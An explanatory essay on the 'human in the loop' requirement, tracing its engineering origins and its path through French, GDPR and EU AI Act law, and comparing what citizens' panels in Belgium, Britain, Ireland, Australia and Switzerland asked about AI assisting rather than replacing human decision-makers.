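# Why citizens' panels ask for AI to assist rather than replace humans, and what a human in the loop can deliver

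## What a human in the loop is, and how the requirement entered law

A human in the loop is a person who must act or give approval before an automated system's output takes effect. People usually propose one because they worry that computers, and now AI systems, will decide matters such as jobs, benefits, medical care or credit without anyone judging the individual case. Citizens' panels on AI keep asking for this kind of human involvement. These panels are groups of ordinary people, mostly drawn by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. European lawmakers have written versions of this requirement into law since 1978.

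Suppose a woman applies to her bank for an €8,000 loan, and the bank's scoring system places her just under the cut-off based on her income and payment history. With a human in the loop, the score goes to a loan officer, and the bank sends no decision until the officer acts. The officer can call the applicant, learn that she missed payments only while she was in hospital, and approve the loan anyway. With a human on the loop, the system sends refusals automatically while an employee monitors its decisions. The employee can stop a refusal or suspend the whole system, but a refusal stands unless the employee intervenes. With a human over the loop, nobody reviews the woman's application. A credit committee sets the cut-off, decides which loans the system may handle, and reviews the overall results every few months. If it finds that the system refuses too many people with a gap in their earnings,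 it can change the rules, which will help later applicants but not this one.

The loan officer is a reviewer, someone who checks a system's output and may accept it or depart from it (an override). Human oversight is the wider legal term and covers everyone in the example who monitors, interprets, overrides or stops the system to reduce harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, concentrates on oversight while a system is running because, according to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a person can then still intervene before an output takes effect.

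Reviewers can fail in two ways that look much alike from outside. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without properly examining them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. An officer with two hundred files to review in one afternoon may rubber-stamp refusals even with a low opinion of the scoring system. Another may read the hospital's letter carefully and still follow the score because it came from a computer. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

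A person can therefore have a place in the process without having much influence on the decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They deliberately include people who only rubber-stamp decisions, because lawmakers regularly put people in this position without making sure that they can do the job. Other scholars use the term only for people with some meaningful influence. The use of related terms also varies. Crootof, Kaminski and Price count many humans "on the loop" as humans in the loop, and Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, note that Singapore's model framework for AI governance uses "over the loop" where most writers would use "on the loop".

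### Where the phrase came from

Anderson and Fort searched old technical reports for the phrase and found its earliest use in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they think engineers were probably already using something similar in the mid-1940s. The setting was missile fire control. In a control loop, a sensor takes a measurement, a controller works out a correction, an actuator carries it out, and the sensor measures again. An operator who keeps a sight on a moving target is one link in that loop. Operators are hard to design for because people adjust their behaviour to the task and no single equation describes them. Birmingham and Taylor, who wrote about this problem in 1954, wanted the operator's part to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier" and preferred a mechanical component wherever one would do. These early designers hoped to simplify the human's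 part or remove it, which is close to the opposite of what a citizens' panel wants.

The early engineers also gave people a second role, watching the machine for safety. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this role with aviation, where the human's job is to prevent unintended harm, as when a pilot monitors an autopilot. They trace a separate role to autonomous weapons, where the human's job is to authorise a consequential act. By 1988 "out of the loop" was military jargon for a control system with no human presence, and writers came to apply it to decisions such as launching nuclear missiles or killing by drone. The standard of "meaningful human control" belongs to the debate over autonomous weapons.

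In machine learning, "human in the loop" took on another meaning in the early 1990s: a person who helps train an algorithm by labelling data or correcting outputs. A bank employee who marks payslips that the software has misread is in the loop in this sense, but has no say in loan decisions.

One word thus came to cover both feedback and control. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier writers on automation had distinguished between the two. In Sheridan's diagram of a remotely supervised machine, information runs from the sensors to a person and instructions run back to the actuators, so the person is part of an actual loop. When Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 about the poor performance of operators who were out of the loop, they chiefly meant people who had lost track of what the machine was doing, which is a matter of information. Similarly, a person who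 asks a colleague to keep her in the loop wants news and does not normally expect to have to act on it. In interactive machine learning, human corrections improve the system's later outputs. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a real loop, but nobody designed it to provide oversight.

A loan decision fits none of these pictures well. Data about the applicant go in from several sources, a refusal comes out, and usually nothing returns to those sources. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the metaphor obscures more than it explains in deployed decision systems. The phrase is probably too common to retire, but it can mislead in practice. A bank could truthfully advertise a human in the loop because a manager receives weekly reports or a clerk corrects training data, even though neither can do anything for the woman with the hospital stay.

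### From France's law of 1978 to the AI Act of 2024

Legislators mostly did not use the word "loop". *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces the European rule to sections 2 and 3 of France's law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms. Section 2 barred courts from basing decisions that appraised human conduct on any automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private firms could use such processing for these decisions, but not as the sole basis. A bank, for example, could consider a computer's profile if something else also went into the decision, but a judge could not consider one at all. Section 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and logic used against them.

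The wording suggests a fear that a computer's description of a person would take the place of the person. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, treats dignity as the basis of the European approach. The rule spread slowly, and the only other early examples Bygrave lists are laws in Portugal (1991) and Spain (1992).

In its 1990 commentary on a draft rule for the whole Community, the European Commission warned that if powerful institutions decided solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow", that person would lose the capacity to affect the decision. Its amended proposal of 1992 added that a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This second concern describes automation bias and applies to decisions in which a human does take part.

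Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, which the EU adopted on 24 October 1995, addressed the first fear more directly than the second. It required member states to grant every person the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The right applied when the decision had legal or other significant effects and the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. A firm could still make such a decision in the course of a contract if the person got what she had asked for, or if there were suitable safeguards, such as a chance to put her point of view. A law could also authorise such decisions if it provided safeguards.

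The Commission had already said in 1992 that a bank could approve a loan on the score alone. If the score was bad, the bank should take more care, for example by deferring its final answer until somebody had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. In the terms of the example above, that puts a human in the loop only for refusals.

Bygrave thought the principle important and the drafting weak. He compared Article 15 to a house of cards, because it applied only if four conditions held at once. The word "solely" was a particular difficulty. Read strictly, it would leave the article covering no decisions, because people write every program. Bygrave proposed to read it as including any decision on which no person exercises real influence, even if somebody formally signs it, but this reading was not written into the Directive. States could also choose how strong to make the rule. Norway gave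 individuals a right they had to invoke, whereas Belgium prohibited such decisions, subject to the exceptions.

The concern went beyond mistakes. In Bygrave's reading, being judged by a machine could in some circumstances be insulting enough on its own to count as a significant effect. A perfectly accurate scoring system would not remove that objection, and neither would a reviewer who made the scores more accurate but never looked at the applicant's own account.

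The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), which the EU adopted on 27 April 2016, repealed the Directive. As a regulation, it bound firms and authorities directly, without the need for national laws to implement it. Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, kept the core of the old right but no longer required the processing to evaluate personal aspects. It also added explicit consent to the exceptions for contract and legal authorisation. A firm that relies on consent or contract must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example and lists discrimination among the dangers. Mendoza and Bygrave, in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judge the protection stronger on paper than that of Article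 15 but have doubts about its effect in practice.

Other policies also use the "solely" formula. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that 20 took this approach.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) did use the loop vocabulary. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019 as advice, with no legal force. The group wanted oversight so that AI systems would not undermine human autonomy or cause other harm, and it offered three arrangements. Human in the loop meant that people could intervene in every decision cycle of a system. Human on the loop meant that people could intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. Human in command, which corresponds roughly to a human over the loop, meant that people would oversee the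 system's activity as a whole, including its social and economic effects, and decide when and how to use it.

The group did not recommend a reviewer for every decision. According to Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, human intervention at that level is in many cases neither possible nor necessarily desirable. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, changed the requirement by rendering "every decision cycle" as every stage of the AI lifecycle. People who never see a decision about an applicant would meet that version.

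The European Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021. In a passage Green quotes, it described human oversight, together with other measures, as "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks of AI to safety and fundamental rights. The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. Article 14, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes as *Human oversight*, covers high-risk AI systems, including most systems that score individuals' creditworthiness. Providers, the bodies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This wording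 is broader than the usual definition because it also covers over-reliance by people who have no contrary evidence.

The two laws apply under different conditions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives the refused applicant a right against the bank only if the refusal was solely automated, so it ceases to apply once a loan officer has genuine influence over the decision. Under the AI Act, the provider and the bank have duties even when an officer is involved. Article 14 calls for particular attention to automation bias in systems that only supply recommendations to human decision-makers. The provider has to build the scoring system so that the officer can question it, and the bank, as deployer (the body that uses the system), has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties hold whether or not an applicant complains, and they also cover the situation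 that worried the Commission in 1992, in which a person makes the decision but the machine's answer looks too objective to dispute.

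## What citizens' panels asked for, and why

Organisers of a citizens' panel usually write to several thousand random addresses. They then draw a group of volunteers that resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The members question experts, argue in small groups and vote on recommendations. They normally meet over several days and receive a modest fee. A poll records what people think when asked, while a panel should show what they would want after learning about the subject. One weakness of the method is that few people accept the invitation. About 7 in 100 did so in Belgium, and only 2 or 3 in 100 in Australia and French-speaking Switzerland.

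### The Belgian panel of 2024

While Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2024, its foreign ministry convened a citizens' panel on AI. The organisers posted 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 positive replies and selected 60 people. They deliberately over-represented people aged 16 to 24, some of whom were about to vote in a European election for the first time. Over three weekends between February and April, the members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, questioned experts and wrote nine messages, which appear in the Belgian presidency's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024).

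Two of the panel's nine messages, message 1 on work and message 9 on the human in the loop, ask that AI help people without replacing them. The other seven deal with education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world and global agreements. The panel approved all nine almost unanimously. One member abstained on message 9 because he felt he had hardly been able to join the debate, though he did not dispute the content.

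In message 1 the panel assumed that jobs would change. It cited an estimate, which it attributed to the International Monetary Fund, that AI would probably change the jobs of about 60% of workers and that 7% of jobs would disappear. It wanted training and help for people who have to change occupation, and suggested that a tax on robots might pay for this. It did not ask for a ban on automating any occupation. If AI reduces teachers' paperwork, the panel wanted them to have more time for students. It wanted the hours AI saves in hospitals to go to patients and not put new pressure on staff. Several of the risks the panel listed concern money more than employment, such as lower pay when a machine takes over part of a job, or a shortage of funds for social security when fewer people work.

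Message 9 repeats the phrase about helping and not replacing, but applies it to decisions. The panel knew that EU rules already contained a human-in-the-loop principle, but wrote that many citizens were still worried. It traced the worry to a need for human contact and a fear of losing it. The panel wanted people to take part throughout a process that uses AI, so that they can explain or intervene, rather than just have "the last word" at the end. It thought this mattered most where the risk is high and where nobody has explicitly consented to the use of AI, and one of its two examples was a loan decision. For the woman who applied for €8,000, it would mean an officer who asks about the missed payments while the bank is still assessing her, and who can tell her afterwards how the bank reached its answer.

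The panel had time to discuss only two fields in detail. In medicine, it wanted doctors involved in the whole process. AI could supply information but must not prescribe drugs or make decisions on its own. A doctor who has treated someone for years knows the patient's history and may notice what the system has missed, if the doctor does not simply defer to it. Some members also saw a risk in relying on doctors, because family doctors are not specialists and some doctors have ties to particular drug companies. These members thought AI might make diagnoses more objective. In its message on research, the panel wrote that AI does not get tired and is less prone to error. It reasoned that both humans and AI make mistakes, and that humans should make the final decision because "People can be held accountable," so its case for the doctor did not rest mainly on accuracy.

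On defence, the panel insisted that humans bear ultimate responsibility, but members could accept a decision by a machine if people had intervened in the input phase and controlled the data it used. This is closer to having a human over the loop than in it. Members also expected machines, which have no emotions, to hit targets more precisely and perhaps sometimes to favour staying out of a conflict. It seems odd that the panel was stricter about a prescription than about an attack. A possible explanation is that patients fear losing their relationship with their doctor, whereas hardly anyone has a relationship with the officer who selects targets.

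The members who made these demands had become less afraid of AI. They answered the same questionnaire before and after the panel, on a five-point scale. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. By the end, then, members hardly thought AI would replace workers, yet they still asked that it not do so. They seem to have meant message 1 as a condition for accepting AI.

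The panel presented its work on 25 May 2024. The Belgian FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues* quotes the Prime Minister as saying that the outcomes "can feed into" EU policies, and reports that a vice-president of the European Commission praised the vision as an inspiration for all levels of government. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met, so message 9 came too late to influence the Act's text.

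### What other panels asked for

A British jury had reached similar conclusions in 2018. The RSA, a charity that works on social reform, brought together 25 to 29 people for four days and asked them under what conditions, if any, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems. According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, the jurors wanted such systems to make predictions and a trained professional to make the decisions. They wanted the professional to know how accurate the predictions are and be free to consider other factors. They also said that someone capable of empathy should deliver serious decisions, such as a refusal of medical treatment, preferably in person. Finally, they asked for regular audits by independent outsiders and for a way to appeal.

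Jurors were less sure that the professional would stay in charge. One rejected the idea that these systems merely inform people: "it's making decisions for you. People are lazy." Jurors also did not always prefer a human. They became more favourable to automated assessments for pay rises and promotions, which a line manager would otherwise decide alone. One woman preferred the system because she believed her employer was discriminating against her because of her age.

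IPPOSI, a body that brings together patient groups, scientists and industry, organised the Irish jury of 2024, which dealt only with healthcare. *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes how 24 jurors heard evidence in six online sessions between September and December and drafted most of their recommendations over one weekend. A recommendation passed if at least 80% of the jurors loved it, liked it or could live with it. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that the jurors based all 25 recommendations on the belief that AI "should always work alongside humans, never replacing them".

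Much of what the jurors asked for, however, would not involve individual patients directly. They wanted a statutory regulator that could license users of AI and punish breaches, a separate commissioner to handle complaints, and contingency plans for system failures. They also asked for human oversight and staff training. The broadcaster RTÉ reported that they supported the early use of low-risk tools under human monitoring. iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) mentions that the process also produced a minority report, so some jurors evidently had reservations.

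The Australian jury of 2023 went furthest towards replacing the individual reviewer with institutions. Carter, Aquino and colleagues asked 30 people in which circumstances, if any, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease (*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, 2024). The process took 18 days, mostly online, and 28 jurors took part in the final deliberations. Their worries were similar to the Belgians'. They feared that care would lose human contact and empathy, and that clinicians would lose skills and become complacent about the system's failings.

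Yet none of the jurors' 15 recommendations requires a clinician to approve each output. They asked for a national charter under an independent body, training for staff before they use a system, mandatory monitoring and reporting, and continual evaluation. They said a system should be approved only if it performs at least as well as current standard care. They also said patients should be able to accept or refuse the use of AI, which gives a kind of veto to patients rather than clinicians. Every recommendation needed the support of at least 24 jurors, and 13 of the 15 were unanimous.

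The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland shows a similar gap between the principle and the remedies. Forty people met over two weekends in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In the preamble to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), they call AI a "good servant, bad master", reject AI making decisions in their place, and ask for limits on its ability to decide autonomously. This is as strong a statement about human authority as any panel has made, yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals asks for a human reviewer. The members proposed a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for human creations, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. To protect human contact, they wanted more public money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre.

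A smaller British panel also put its trust in governance. Its 11 members followed the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted in November 2023. Davies lists their seven recommendations in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. They include a global governing body, a flight recorder for AI models, like an aircraft's, that investigators could open when things go wrong, and training for "a world of work alongside AI", but not a human veto.

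More panels may follow. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That spring, 99 people attended a one-day event in Edinburgh, and the event's report also supports the idea, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. But the Edinburgh event was a stakeholder assembly, so it is poor evidence of what people drawn by lot would say.

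### The reasons, and what "replace" means

The panels gave at least six reasons for keeping people involved, often without distinguishing between them. They are worth separating because a reviewer who checks an output at the end of a process addresses some of them much better than others.

Of the reasons panels gave for keeping humans involved, accountability best supports having a human reviewer. The Belgian panellists wanted someone who could answer for a diagnosis or an attack, and the RSA's jurors asked whether a human would always be responsible for a computer's decisions. A reviewer gives the public a named person to hold responsible, but blaming that person is fair only if they had the time, information and power to decide differently.

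The wish to catch errors also seems at first to call for a human reviewer. The Belgian panel's family doctor knows things about the patient that are not in the data, and the RSA's jurors wanted health staff to be able to question a result that goes against their professional judgement. The Australians mostly wanted to catch errors by testing systems before approval and monitoring them in use. A test on thousands of cases can reveal that a system performs badly for one ethnic group. A doctor who sees one patient at a time could easily miss that, but may spot an unusual case that the test did not cover. Testing and review catch different mistakes, so the Australian recommendations do not make the Belgian one redundant.

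Panel members also wanted someone to talk to, who would listen and break bad news with some kindness. This kind of contact is separate from human review. A reviewer who never meets the patient or the applicant provides none of it, however good the review, while a doctor can provide all of it and still pass on a result that no human has checked.

Understanding and trust come next in the Belgian panel's message. The panel believed that people accept an outcome more readily when they can see how and why someone reached it. The RSA's jurors wanted explanations for a more practical purpose, such as helping a rejected job applicant do better next time. A patient usually cannot change the facts behind a medical decision, so several jurors saw less use in telling patients what would have had to be different. A reviewer can help people understand a decision only if the system provides something to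 explain.

The panels also worried that people would lose skills. The Belgians wanted every profession to keep enough basic knowledge to take over if a cyberattack or power cut disabled the AI, and the Australians listed the loss of clinical skills among the harms. Reviewing an AI's work depends on such skills but may not preserve them, because a doctor who only confirms a system's findings gets little practice in making them.

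Finally, the Belgian and Swiss panels both wanted support for people whose jobs disappear, and the Swiss panel wanted the companies responsible to help pay for it. Before the Swiss assembly met, its organisers surveyed 734 residents and found that 59% were very or extremely concerned about job losses, compared with 81% for malicious uses such as hacking. A rule requiring human review may protect no jobs other than the reviewer's.

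"Assist, not replace" can therefore be a claim about jobs (who does the work and earns a living from it), about authority (who decides), or about relationships (whom people deal with when they are ill, in trouble or short of money).

The bank from the earlier example could satisfy any one of these claims and violate the others. Suppose it dismisses nine of its ten loan officers and keeps the tenth to approve or overturn refusals. If that officer has real power, a human retains authority, but nine jobs are gone and the applicant still speaks to nobody. Or suppose the bank keeps all ten to telephone applicants and discuss decisions that only the system can make. This preserves jobs and relationships but not human authority. A law that requires a reviewer mainly addresses the claim about authority. The panels' slogan shouldn't be read only as support for such a law, particularly since the Belgian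 panel gave a need for contact as the reason for its own message on the human in the loop.

### The juries that chose an unexplained system

Two other British juries reached a result that seems to conflict with the Belgian panel's. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The UK's data protection regulator and a publicly financed patient safety research centre funded the study, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021).

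The jurors voted on three automated systems in four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and a criminal justice case that depended on the risk of reoffending. System A was less accurate than a human expert but gave a full explanation. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, so people could know which factors mattered but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

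| Share of the 36 jurors who | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chose system A (least accurate, full explanation) | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| chose system B (in between) | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| chose system C (most accurate, no explanation) | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |
| called an explanation very or fairly important | 28% | 36% | 67% | 72% |

In the health scenarios, the jurors considered the harm a wrong answer could do. A fast and correct stroke diagnosis saves lives, and one juror noted that most patients do not ask how the doctor reached it. Another compared a kidney patient to a lottery winner, who only needs to know that she has won. In recruitment, the jurors doubted that there was one best person for a job, so extra accuracy mattered less to them, while feedback could help rejected applicants. In criminal justice, many distrusted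 the data and doubted that a machine could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. They also wanted offenders to learn which factors they could work on.

The difference between health and the other fields is large, but the study's design may explain some of it. In the health scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker for people with strokes. In the other two scenarios, the witnesses represented those who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the votes. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, and real systems do not always force such a choice. Most of the jurors had answered an advert on a job website. The two groups also disagreed on some questions. In recruitment, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose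 system B, while Manchester split evenly between all three systems.

Even with these reservations, the British jurors' votes count against part of what the Belgians said. The Belgians named medical diagnosis as a case in which people should be able to explain and intervene, and they expected insight into a decision to make it more acceptable. But almost none of the British jurors wanted an explanation if it meant a less accurate diagnosis. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields rather than grant a right to an explanation in all circumstances.

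The votes do not show whether jurors thought a human should decide, because all three options were automated systems. Nobody could vote for a doctor who could overrule system C. There are signs that many jurors would have wanted one. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 had said they were not very or not at all comfortable with a future in which more decisions are fully automated. During the kidney scenario, jurors saw conveying the decision and answering questions as part of a doctor's role. In both health scenarios, they asked who would be responsible for a mistake.

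The RSA's jury is better evidence on this point, because its members considered both issues. They too generally valued accuracy above explanation in healthcare, provided the data were sound, but they also wanted human oversight of significant decisions more strongly there than in any other field. People can evidently do without an explanation and still want a doctor in charge. This is awkward in practice, because a doctor who reviews system C's output has no reasoning to inspect and can only compare the result with their own opinion, which by assumption is wrong more often than the system.

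### How far the organisers shaped the answers

Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, doubt that panels of this kind reveal what citizens want. They use "citizenwashing" to mean that an institution creates the illusion of acting on behalf of the public while steering the public towards a policy the institution already has. They attended every session of the Belgian panel and of a European Commission panel on virtual worlds in 2023. Missions Publiques, a consultancy, helped to organise both.

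Petit and Oleart object first that the Belgian organisers, by asking for views on the "further evolution and development" of AI in Europe, left no room to ask whether AI should develop in that way at all. They also criticise the choice of the more than 40 experts, who came mostly from research, consulting and business and included no critical voices from trade unions or digital rights groups. Members received no briefing at the start, but they did receive a list of books and films that included works by senior Microsoft executives. When one member remarked that a discussion of AI in war had left out Israel's conduct in Gaza, a moderator interrupted and called on someone else.

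Most seriously, the organisers changed the selection of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the members' view of AI, which they thought had become too critical. This change may partly explain the rise in trust from 2.6 to 3.8, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union presented as evidence that deliberation transforms attitudes.

Petit and Oleart do not discuss the message on the human in the loop, and their general conclusion fits some of the nine messages better than others. The calls for investment and for European champions match EU policy. But the panel also called monopolies in AI a possible danger to democracy, described a universal basic income as worth exploring, and objected that the AI Act treats deepfakes as a low risk. These positions suggest that the panel did more than endorse current policy. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking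 working groups, but they also attended the joint sessions and report that similar arguments came up in both languages.

A foreign ministry, a patients' platform, a group of university researchers, a technical university and a charity ran the other panels, and they are unlikely to have had the same policy to promote. The RSA's jury had funding from the AI company DeepMind and still asked for outside audits. The RSA and Australian questions also included the words "if any", so those jurors could answer that nobody should use the technology. In all five cases, people worried that AI would displace human judgement or contact. If the organisers' influence mostly favoured AI, as Petit and Oleart maintain, it cannot easily explain this worry.

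The experts who briefed the panels may have influenced the form the worry took more than the worry itself. "Human in the loop" is an expert's phrase, and the Belgian panel adopted it after a presentation on the AI Act, a law that already required human oversight. The Australian and Swiss panels had much the same concerns but did not demand a human reviewer. The RSA's experts repeatedly assured jurors that the police tool under discussion only supported a custody officer's decision, which made "support, don't decide" an easy conclusion to reach. That conclusion also suits anyone who wants to introduce AI, because it lets the project go ahead as long as a person remains somewhere in the process.

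Framing probably mattered most on the subject of jobs. The RSA describes anxiety about machines displacing workers as pervasive throughout its jury. Its facilitators treated this as a distraction, reassured people that the systems would support staff, and pointed to the jury's question on the wall. In Belgium, the experts included no critical trade union voice, and the panel made individuals, employers and unions all responsible for adapting. The Swiss assembly, which chose its own issues, was the one that asked for a levy on companies whose AI destroys jobs. Comparing two panels cannot prove that the agenda caused the difference. Still, the published recommendations are probably a better guide to what people think about authority and human contact than to how much they fear for their work.

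## The lawmakers' case for requiring a human overseer

A citizens' panel can ask for human involvement in general terms, but lawmakers who agree have to decide who the human is, what that person must be able to do, and what happens if nobody can do it. The EU's AI Act covers these points in the most detail, though its oversight duties do not apply yet. The United Kingdom, Canada and the United States have weaker requirements or apply them to fewer organisations.

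### The official reasons

European laws open with recitals, paragraphs that explain the law but impose no duties. In the Council of the EU's final text of the AI Act, the recitals mostly present oversight as a way to reduce risk. With a high-risk system's intended purpose in mind, its provider must also manage risks, use suitable data, and make the system accurate and robust. Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after these steps, including risks from misuse the provider could have foreseen.

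In the loan example, the provider built the scoring system to predict repayment, not to recognise that a hospital stay explains the missed payments. A loan officer can make that connection without knowing any statistics. The lawmakers also expected systems to behave differently in use than in testing. *Recital 91*, a passage of the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the need to monitor performance "in a real-life setting" as a reason for placing duties on deployers as well as providers.

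A second reason is that somebody should hear the person affected. This reason comes more from data protection law than from the AI Act, which does not require an overseer to speak to the applicant. Article 22 of the GDPR pairs human intervention with the right to express a view and contest the decision. These belong together because an applicant's explanation is useless unless it reaches someone who can act on it.

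The recital on courts comes closest to the panels' language. AI tools may support judges, but the "final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The same recital mentions the right to a fair trial and to an effective remedy. Even a very accurate system would not remove this concern, because a judge answers for a judgment by giving reasons that a higher court can examine. But a recital is not binding on its own, and the Act's operative provisions only class AI tools that help courts interpret facts and law as high-risk. That brings in the ordinary oversight duties but does not reserve the judgment for a human.

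Lawmakers also want people to accept AI. The recitals repeat the 2019 ethics guidelines, which list human agency and oversight as one of seven principles for trustworthy AI. Under that principle, AI should be a tool that serves people and respects their dignity and autonomy. One of the Act's stated aims is to promote the "uptake" of trustworthy AI, so lawmakers have an economic reason to require oversight as well as a protective one. For example, a bank will find it easier to sell automated loans if customers believe somebody can correct mistakes.

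According to Recital 66, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, are necessary to mitigate risks effectively, and no measure that restricts trade less is reasonably available. How much oversight reduces risk is an empirical question, but the recital cites no evidence of how well overseers perform.

### What the provider must build

The provider's basic duty under Article 14 is to make effective oversight possible. In the European Commission's consolidated version of July 2026, this duty extends to the screens and controls people use, and the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

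The provider can build measures into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the bank's case, a built-in measure might be a screen showing the officer which factors lowered a score. A measure for the bank to carry out might be an instruction to read the applicant's letter whenever a score falls just below the cut-off.

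The recitals add that, where appropriate, the system should have operational limits it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. It should also help the overseer decide whether, when and how to step in. The instructions for use should describe the oversight measures and the system's known limitations in a language the deployer's staff can easily understand, with examples where helpful.

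Article 14 then lists what the overseer must be able to do. Applied to the loan officer, the list runs as follows:

- understand what the scoring system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, such as a sudden rise in refusals of self-employed applicants;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its scores;
- interpret a score correctly, using whatever tools are available for this;
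- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The Act requires that people have the abilities on this list, such as being able to override the system, but in general it does not require them to approve each decision or even to look at it. The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 therefore seems to allow a human on the loop, such as a bank employee who monitors the refusals that the system sends by itself and can reverse any of them. A human over the loop, such as a credit committee that sees only quarterly totals, would probably not be enough on its own, because the committee cannot override the output in a particular case.

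This falls short of what the Belgian panel asked for, which was human involvement throughout the process, because an overseer can have every ability on the list without using any of them in the case of the woman who wants €8,000.

### When two people must confirm a match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. This category excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

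Suppose a stadium uses such a system, where the law permits it, to find supporters whom a court has banned, and the system matches a visitor's face to one of them. Here Article 14 of the Act does require humans in the loop. The stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The official reason for requiring two people to verify a match, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, is that a wrong match can have significant consequences for a person. The recital also keeps the burden on deployers small. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may operate the system, and it can be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. Such a log can prove that two people clicked, but it is weak evidence of how carefully either of them looked.

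The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers a two-person check disproportionate. The case for the check is arguably strongest in these fields, because a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim. Even so, the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a remote biometric system's output.

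### What the deployer must do

A stop button is useless unless someone has permission to press it. The deployer therefore has to assign people to use the provider's tools, as RTR, Austria's regulator for broadcasting and telecommunications, explains.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these people to have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". The bank can still decide how to organise its staff and resources when it implements the provider's measures. The article sets no maximum number of files per officer or minimum time per file. A regulator could argue that two hundred files in an afternoon leave an officer without the necessary support, but it would have to base that argument on a general phrase.

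The deployer has further duties that do not depend on anyone reviewing individual decisions. It must follow the provider's instructions, ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, and monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

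A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as having met the duty to monitor the system, but it must still assign competent people to oversight.

Under the Act, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers that use a high-risk system listed in the Act to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people. The woman would therefore find out that the bank used a scoring system in refusing her, even if an officer signed the refusal. Article 86 also lets her ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

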